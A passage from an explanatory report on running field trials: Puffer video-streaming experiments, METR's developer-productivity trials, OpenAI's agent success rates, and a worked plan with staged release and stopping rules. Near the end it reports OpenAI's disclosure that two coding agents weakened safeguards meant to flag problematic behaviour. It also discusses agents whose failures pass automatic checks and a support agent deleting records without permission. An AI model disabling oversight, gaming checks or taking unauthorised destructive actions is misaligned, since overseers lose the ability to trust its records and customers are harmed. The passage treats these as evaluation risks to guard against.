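The earlier figure is probably imprecise. In Puffer's comparison of six algorithms from late January to early April 2019, each algorithm averaged only about 55 days of video. Scaling Puffer's later margins of error to that amount gives about ±60%, and the margin for a single month would be wider. The measured improvement also depends on the starting date. Fugu stalled only 0.06% of the time during nine days in January 2019, so a comparison with that period would have shown a smaller improvement or none.

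However, other evidence suggests that Puffer's mix of connections changed. In the main 2019 trial, 20% of streams had an average throughput below 6 Mbps, compared with 14% in January 2020. By April and May 2021, according to Patel and colleagues, fewer than 6.5% of traces were below about 5.5 Mbps, the average bitrate of the best version. These figures come from different sets of streams and use slightly different thresholds, but the fall is large.

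A change in the mix could halve the stall ratio by itself. Slow connections accounted for 14% of viewing time and 83% of stalls in 2019. If their share of viewing time fell to 5%, and stalls per hour stayed the same on both slow and fast connections, then

new stall ratio ÷ old stall ratio = 0.83 × (5/14) + 0.17 × (95/86) = 0.48.

This calculation explains how the stall ratio could fall, but not why there were fewer slow connections. People with slow connections may have given up on Puffer or bought faster ones. Recruitment could also have changed, for example if Puffer stopped paying people to watch. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

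| Explanation | Stalls in viewers' first sessions, 2019 to 2025 | Speed for people who kept watching | Return rate after a first session with a worse algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly served viewers left | Little change | Little change | Lower |
| Home connections got faster | Fewer | Higher | About the same |
| Recruitment changed | Fewer | Little change | About the same |

First sessions are useful because no viewer has yet had a reason to leave. The rate at which viewers return after that session would be the most direct test of survivorship. Puffer assigns algorithms at random, so people whose first session used a poor algorithm should otherwise resemble those who got a good one. If the group with the poor algorithm came back less often, poor video was driving viewers away. Survivorship may not be the only explanation, but the return rate would help to show how much it contributed.

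This analysis requires linking each person's sessions over several years. Puffer's public records omit internet addresses to protect privacy, but Yan and colleagues offered to help researchers use such fields in aggregated form.

If viewers with poor connections tended to stop using Puffer, its results would be less relevant to a service whose customers have worse connections than the viewers who remain. The comparisons between algorithms would still be fair, because each algorithm would get a random share of those viewers.

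### How well an old version of Fugu lasted

Yan's team originally retrained Fugu's predictor every day on the previous two weeks of data, which took about six hours on a 48-core server. To test whether this helped, they randomly assigned viewers to the daily version or to one of four fixed versions, trained in February, March, April and May 2019. The comparison ran intermittently between August 2019 and January 2020 and covered 490,596 streams. The fixed versions did as well as the daily one, although the oldest was 11 months old by the end.

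*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) covers a longer period, from April 2020 to October 2022. The daily version stalled 4.17% less on average than the February 2019 version and had 0.17% better picture quality. The reduction in stalls is too small to distinguish reliably from chance on a service of Puffer's size.

The age of the training data may have mattered less than its contents. Fugu's daily retraining used random samples, which, like Unagi's training traces, came mostly from fast connections. Dietmüller and colleagues built Memento, which selects training examples differently:

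1. It groups similar examples into batches and estimates how many other batches resemble each one.
2. When its memory of a million examples is full, it mostly discards batches that resemble many others. It makes these choices partly at random, so that meaningless noise also disappears eventually.
3. It retrains the predictor only when its estimate of how much of the memory's coverage is new since the last training reaches 10%.

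From October 2022 to July 2023, Fugu retrained with Memento stalled 14% less than the February 2019 version, with almost the same picture quality. Each version streamed about 10.8 years of video. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 10%, by a rough calculation from Puffer's earlier margins of error, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Memento retrained Fugu four times in the first eight days and only three times in the next nine months, which suggests that Puffer's traffic contained few new patterns.

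An agent's advantage can shrink even if its training data has not become outdated. Fugu stalled about 32% less than BBA in the 2019 trial. Patel and colleagues' figures for October 2022 to October 2023 imply that the February 2019 version stalled only about 14% less than BBA. This difference could be partly due to chance. If the lead did shrink, faster connections are a more plausible cause than old training data, because most sensible algorithms do well on fast connections and daily retraining had made little difference up to 2022.

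### When to expect an agent to become outdated

Puffer is poorly suited to studying rapid change. It still streams six broadcast networks to people in the United States, and Yan's team suggested that the audience may not have changed enough for retraining to help. A commercial service may add new countries, devices and types of video within a year.

Dietmüller and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In the first, the agent meets situations that were rare or absent in its training data, such as viewers on satellite connections. Its old examples are still correct, but it also needs new ones. In the second, the same situation leads to a different result. For example, a service might switch to a new congestion controller that delivers the same chunk in 0.7 seconds instead of 1 second. The old examples are then wrong, and keeping them can make predictions worse.

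The second kind is harder to detect because the agent's inputs may look normal. With Fugu, a service can easily watch for it by comparing predicted and actual download times, since the server can check each prediction within seconds. Maguro only chooses a version, so its operator would have to detect a change in stalls or picture quality, which takes much more data.

Old data can also become useful again. Dietmüller and colleagues found that some rare patterns on Puffer became more common for a few days and then faded. An agent trained only on the latest two weeks of data may have forgotten them by the time they return.

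### Carrying a result to another site

Judging whether a trial's result holds elsewhere starts with listing how the trial differs from the intended service and which result each difference could change. For example, a company might want to use Puffer's results to choose an algorithm for short clips on phones.

| | Puffer in 2019 | The company's service | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | One, often far from the viewer | Many, close to viewers | Shorter delays, so small chunks lose less speed |
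| Typical visit | 32 minutes | 3 minutes | The first few requests matter much more |
| Buffer | Up to 15 seconds | Up to 60 seconds | Algorithms that build a reserve do better |
| Connections | Mostly fast | Often mobile | Rare failures on Puffer may be common |

*IAR* (2026), a paper on how players recover when a viewer skips to another part of a video, gives a good account of its test conditions, which were one browser family, one machine, one video and four artificial network patterns. It also identifies a result that depends on the choice of video, because the steps in picture quality came from that video's four particular versions.

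Whether a trial's result holds elsewhere can also depend on engineering details. *PIRA* (2025) describes a system that moves downloads between content delivery networks (groups of servers that hold copies of videos). Each move normally slows the download briefly while the player opens a new connection. The company that tested the system keeps connections open for reuse, and the average bitrate differed from the old system's by only 0.4%. A service that closes its connections might lose more bitrate.

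That trial had 450,000 users, and the one in *Towards User-level QoE* used 8% of a video service's traffic, but each took place on a single platform. More users make the result more precise for that platform, but don't show how it would differ on another. Still, a large platform has many kinds of connection, and its operators could learn more by reporting results for each kind separately.

The tester should then choose new sites that differ from the original in ways that could change the ranking, plus at least one that resembles it. If ABR-Arena had included a server at Stanford with American viewers and long sessions, a win for Maguro there would have made the conditions at the other sites a more likely cause of its failure. A loss would have suggested that the cause was the test method, the paid viewers or changes since the earlier trial. Changing the server and the session length separately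 would have narrowed the causes further.

It also helps to retrain the agent on data from one of the new sites and run both versions there. If the retrained version wins and the original loses, the method works but the original training doesn't transfer to the new site. If both lose, the method itself is more likely the problem. This comparison would answer the question Yan's team left open about Fugu.

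The results should appear site by site, because a pooled average mostly describes the site with the most data. Zurich supplied 59% of ABR-Arena's hours. The spread between sites also indicates how uncertain a prediction for another site is. Suppose a new algorithm stalls 30%, 20% and 10% less than the old one at three sites and 20% more at a fourth. The average is 10% less. If these were a random sample of sites, a standard 95% range for a fifth site would be

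average ± 3.18 × s × √(1 + 1/4),

where s is the standard deviation of the four results, about 22 percentage points, and 3.18 allows for there being only four of them. The range runs from 87% less stalling to 67% more. If the differences between sites are real, adding a million viewers at the same four sites would hardly narrow it. Sites chosen to be different aren't a random sample, so the range is only a rough guide, but it is a useful warning against relying on the average.

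Finally, the tester should set a date for repeating the trial and keep at least two unchanged algorithms running until then, one learned and one simple. Puffer has done this with the February 2019 Fugu and BBA, both still running in March 2025. If both get worse, the network or audience has probably changed. If only the learned one gets worse, its training may be out of date.

Repeating the trial very often would give misleading results on a small service. In some months, the version of Fugu retrained daily stalled half as much as the fixed version, and in others twice as much, although the long-run difference was only about 4%. A service of Puffer's size needs about two and a half months to detect a 20% difference between two arms, so a yearly trial of about three months would be reasonable. The service should run the trial sooner if it changes its congestion controller, enters a new country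 or starts to serve a new type of device.

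## Running field trials of AI agents

Puffer's viewers didn't know which algorithm they were using, and most of the algorithms stayed the same for months. People who work with an AI agent know they have one and may refuse to give it up, and its developer may replace the model during a trial.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of AI programming tools run between February and June 2025 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The 16 programmers who took part earned $150 an hour. They worked on large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience with their own project.

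Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

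The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

with an adjustment for how long the developers had expected each job to take. The adjustment mattered because the jobs in the AI arm happened to be slightly harder. Without it, the result would have been 34% more time instead of 19%.

| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
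| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured over 246 tasks | 19% more |

The developers expected a job that takes two hours without AI to take about 91 minutes with it. The measured effect implies about 143 minutes. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the trial is fairly good evidence of a slowdown but leaves its size uncertain.

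Earlier tests had suggested the opposite. Becker and colleagues cite experiments on artificial programming tasks that found speedups of 21% and 56%, and AI models were doing well on programming benchmarks. As in Bean's study of medical advice, good test scores didn't predict how people would do with the tools. Studies of real work had found increases of 14% to 51% in output, but they measured output by counting lines of code, saved changes or submissions for review, all of which AI can raise without getting more work done.

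METR's data shows how counting lines of code could mislead. Jobs in the AI arm took 19% longer, but they produced 47% more lines of code relative to the time that developers had forecast. A trial that measured lines would probably have reported a large gain. METR avoided this by having developers define each job before it was randomly assigned to an arm.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results, which may be where the extra time went. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown, so a newcomer to a small project might have gained a lot from the same tools.

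The 19% figure therefore applies to early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their code very well, and is not an estimate for current agents.

### When people won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, a wider range of projects and pay of $50 an hour. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

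| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 of the original 16 | Late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join, and those who expected the most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

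Random assignment can't correct for developers holding back the jobs best suited to AI, just as it can't correct for Puffer's viewers being self-selected. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average of 27%. If the developer holds back three of the jobs where AI would save 60%, the average saving on the remaining seven is 13%. A perfectly randomized trial of those seven would estimate 13%, however many developers like this one took part.

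A reanalysis of METR's data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speedup may have been even larger on the missing tasks, although data on the submitted tasks can't establish that.

Selection also continued after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned jobs were the slow ones, the remaining jobs would make working without AI look faster than it was. Time was also harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

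METR believes that its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI was speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is reasonable, but it is based partly on developers' self-reports, which were badly wrong in the first trial.

METR is considering several new designs:

- Short, intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI.
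- Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks might not resemble their usual work.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks. However, more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less precise.

A company choosing between two agents can avoid much of this difficulty by giving everyone an agent and randomizing only which one they get. Few people would refuse, and the trial would show which agent works better, though not how much either helps compared with having none.

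### Surveys and company records

METR's figures for 2026 come from a survey and one company's records rather than a randomized trial. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The two can differ because AI may lead people to do jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed one.

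Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains. METR examined seven respondents who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and judged that both were exaggerating.

Staff surveys inside AI companies have similar weaknesses. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's employee survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

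For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

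The acceleration estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. AI plausibly sped up the work, but the team had no similar company working without AI for comparison, so the share of the speedup due to AI depends on the team's judgment about everything else that changed.

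### What OpenAI's success rates measure

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

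These tasks are more relevant than most benchmarks because researchers actually assigned them. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave agents, so the increases don't isolate improvement in the agents.

A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If tasks were split equally between the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 80% of tasks, the same agents would have a rate of 68%. A change in the mix can also lower the rate, since researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

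The way a trial counts unclear outcomes also affects its reported success rate. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's previous report left them out of its success charts. If an agent clearly succeeds at 40 tasks, clearly fails at 40 and has an unclear result on 20, leaving out the unclear tasks gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Even an accurate success rate would not show how much time the agents saved. Consider a three-hour task that takes a researcher 20 minutes to assign and check. If the agent fails, the researcher spends another 30 minutes sorting out the problem and then does the whole task by hand. The expected saving in minutes is

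180p − 20 − 30(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate. At March's 23%, the researcher loses about 2 minutes per task. At October's 46%, the researcher saves about 47. But if assigning and checking takes an hour, the saving at 46% falls to about 7 minutes. METR's first trial suggests that these costs can be large enough to outweigh the benefit.

Another approach is to estimate how long a person working alone would have needed to produce everything that a person and an agent made together. In a study of engineers' use of OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI explains that this gives only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

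*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates from usage data with benchmark-based projections of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. For matched models, the projected lengths are 33 times Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal usage data and 41 times his estimate from Google's.

A gap that large is a good reason not to treat a benchmark's task length as a forecast for ordinary work. But the 80% threshold makes the comparison sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons other than the agent's ability. If 15% of assigned tasks are impossible or too vague for anyone, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Long tasks that the agent could usually do would then fall below the threshold. So although the benchmark overstates what agents do in practice, the usage data may also make them look less capable than they are when a request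 is clear and feasible.

### Tasks taken from companies

A test can also use real companies' work without measuring live use. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned requirements from seven companies into 94 tasks, keeping their vague instructions and mixtures of documents. The best of 14 combinations of model and agent product scored 64.41 out of 100. The models date from around the start of 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

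Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in one product, Claude Code, and 53.45 in another, Codex. The model was the same, so the 11-point difference came from the software around it. A trial should therefore compare complete products and keep each one's model, prompts, tools and settings fixed.

AlphaEval is still an offline test, although its tasks are unusually realistic. No customer depends on the answers, and the agent's work doesn't affect what the company asks for next. Its sample of seven companies is small, and average scores ranged from 30.0 in human resources to 62.0 in technology research. The results can help a company choose which agents to try, but they don't show whether an agent will save it money.

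Popularity is a poor substitute for either kind of test. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between 50 agents' benchmark scores and a measure of their adoption. The true relationship could be stronger, because agents without a published score received a default value, and those without published usage figures received zero for adoption. Even so, people may install an agent because it has a low price or a convenient design, rather than because it works well.

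### Blinding, updates and success checks

Blinding participants is impossible when a trial compares an agent with no agent. Some developers in METR's first trial said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, though the slowdown was similar among those who hadn't. When both arms have an agent, a company can hide the version's name, but regular users may recognize the version from its style or speed. Blinding the people who judge the results is usually easier, because they can grade a finished repair or refund without knowing which agent produced it.

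Model updates are a problem for field trials because a company may not control when its supplier makes them. The simplest solution is a contract that keeps one version available until the trial ends. Otherwise, both arms should run at the same time and the analysis should report each version separately, because pooling the versions would estimate the effect of a mixture that no future customer will receive. Assuming that an update is harmless would be unwise, since 63% of the 27 companies surveyed by Lu and colleagues had low confidence about whether model updates improved their products.

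Automatic success checks may accept work that a person would reject. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a requested change but left out documentation or important tests. A check of the core function alone would pass such work, but a project's maintainers would send it back. METR's trial counted the time needed to satisfy the reviewer, which better measures the developer's effort.

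An imperfect check can hide a real improvement or create a false one. If s is the true success rate, then

measured success rate = s × t + (1 − s) × f,

where t is the share of real successes that the check passes and f is the share of failures that it also passes. Suppose t is 95% and f is 25%. An agent with a true rate of 80% then has a measured rate of 81%, and one with a true rate of 82% has a measured rate of 82.4%. The difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.4, so the trial needs about twice as much data to detect it.

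A more serious problem arises if one agent's failures look like successes more often than the other's. If f rises to 35% for a new agent whose true success rate is still 80%, its measured rate is 83%, so it appears 2 points better than the old one although it solves no more problems. This can easily happen if its developers trained it against a similar check.

### A worked trial plan

Suppose a software company's support agent solves customers' problems in 80% of conversations. The company is considering a more expensive agent and decides that 82% is the smallest improvement worth paying for. The number of independent conversations it needs in each arm is

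n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 and 0.84 have the same meaning as in the calculation for stalls. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 6,000.

But the company assigns customers rather than conversations, so that nobody switches between agents halfway through a problem. If each customer has five conversations and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4. The company then needs about 8,500 conversations per arm, from about 1,700 customers.

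| Success rates to distinguish | Independent conversations per arm | Conversations per arm with five per customer | Customers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 1,260 | 250 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 8,500 | 1,700 |
| 80% and 81% | 24,600 | 34,500 | 6,900 |

Before the trial starts, the company writes down these decisions:

1. The agents are complete products with fixed models, prompts and tools. If a supplier replaces a model, the company reports the results before and after the change separately.
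2. Chance assigns each customer to one agent at their first request, and the customer keeps it throughout the trial.
3. A conversation succeeds if the answer was correct, the agent made no unauthorized changes, and the customer didn't need to ask again within seven days.
4. Every conversation counts from the first message. A customer who gives up or demands a person stays in the analysis, because a bad agent may have caused that.
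5. Staff who grade conversations don't know which agent was involved.
6. The company tracks how often each agent passes customers to human staff, because both arms share the same staff.

At 600 conversations a day across both arms, the trial takes about four weeks. Grading is probably the largest cost. If staff spend five minutes on each of the 17,000 conversations, they need about 1,400 hours.

The company could check all the conversations automatically and have staff grade only 500 per arm. But with the error rates from the earlier example, the correction for the automatic check's mistakes would have a margin of error of about ±3.7 points. That is precise enough to reveal a badly biased check, but not to confirm a 2-point improvement. The company should therefore pay for much more grading or accept that it can detect only larger differences.

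Even the full trial leaves a margin of about ±1.4 points. If the new agent does 2 points better in the trial, the plausible range for the true improvement is 0.6 to 3.4 points. That would be good evidence that the new agent is better, but not that the improvement is at least the 2 points the company wanted. If a model update split the trial into two equal halves, the margin for each half would be about ±2.0 points, and the company might need to extend the trial.

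### Staged release and stopping rules

A trial large enough to measure an agent's success rate can still provide little information about rare harm. Suppose the support agent occasionally deletes a customer's records. If a trial of 8,500 conversations has no deletions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 8,500, or 1 in 2,800, at 95% confidence. For a company with a million conversations a month, that would be about 350 deletions a month.

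Comparing two rare rates is even harder. The company would need about 2.4 million conversations per arm to distinguish one deletion per 100,000 conversations from two, and it would have to let dozens of deletions happen in order to count them.

A staged release limits the damage while the company looks for such problems. In this example, staff first approve every action. In the trial, the agent can act alone but needs approval to delete anything. The company widens access and removes restrictions only after reviewing the previous stage.

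| Stage | Conversations with the new agent | Chance of seeing a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of seeing a harm with a rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every action | 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| Randomized trial | 8,500 | 57% | 8% |
| Wider release | 100,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

These chances assume that the harm is equally likely at every stage and that someone notices it. In the first stage, a harm counts as "seen" when staff block the agent's attempt. Blocked attempts are worth counting because they reveal a fault before it harms a customer. A first stage with no such attempts is only weak evidence of safety, so it should not be the only reason for lifting the restriction on deletions.

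The company also needs stopping rules that depend on the harm. A single attempt to delete records without permission should pause the release until engineers understand the cause. The company shouldn't wait for statistical significance when one more case could be disastrous.

For a less serious mistake, such as a small incorrect refund, the company can set a limit in advance. If the old agent makes this mistake in 0.5% of conversations, the company would expect 10 cases in the new agent's first 2,000. It could stop the trial if there are 20 or more. This rule would stop an agent with the old error rate about 0.3% of the time, one with twice that rate about half the time, and one with three times that rate about 98% of the time.

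This limit applies to one planned check, and daily checks would cause more false alarms. False alarms about harm usually do less damage than missed problems, so a fairly sensitive rule for detecting harm is reasonable. The company should require stronger evidence before stopping the trial early because the new agent seems better.

The records behind a stopping rule must come from a system that the agent can't change. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in an October report that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If an agent can edit its own logs or switch off an alarm, a count of zero incidents may mean only that the monitoring has stopped working. The company running the trial can test for this by triggering the alarm at random times.

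After a major model update, the agent should return to an earlier stage of the trial. Thousands of safe conversations with the previous model are only weak evidence that the new one is safe, especially if the company has since removed the restrictions that would have contained a mistake.
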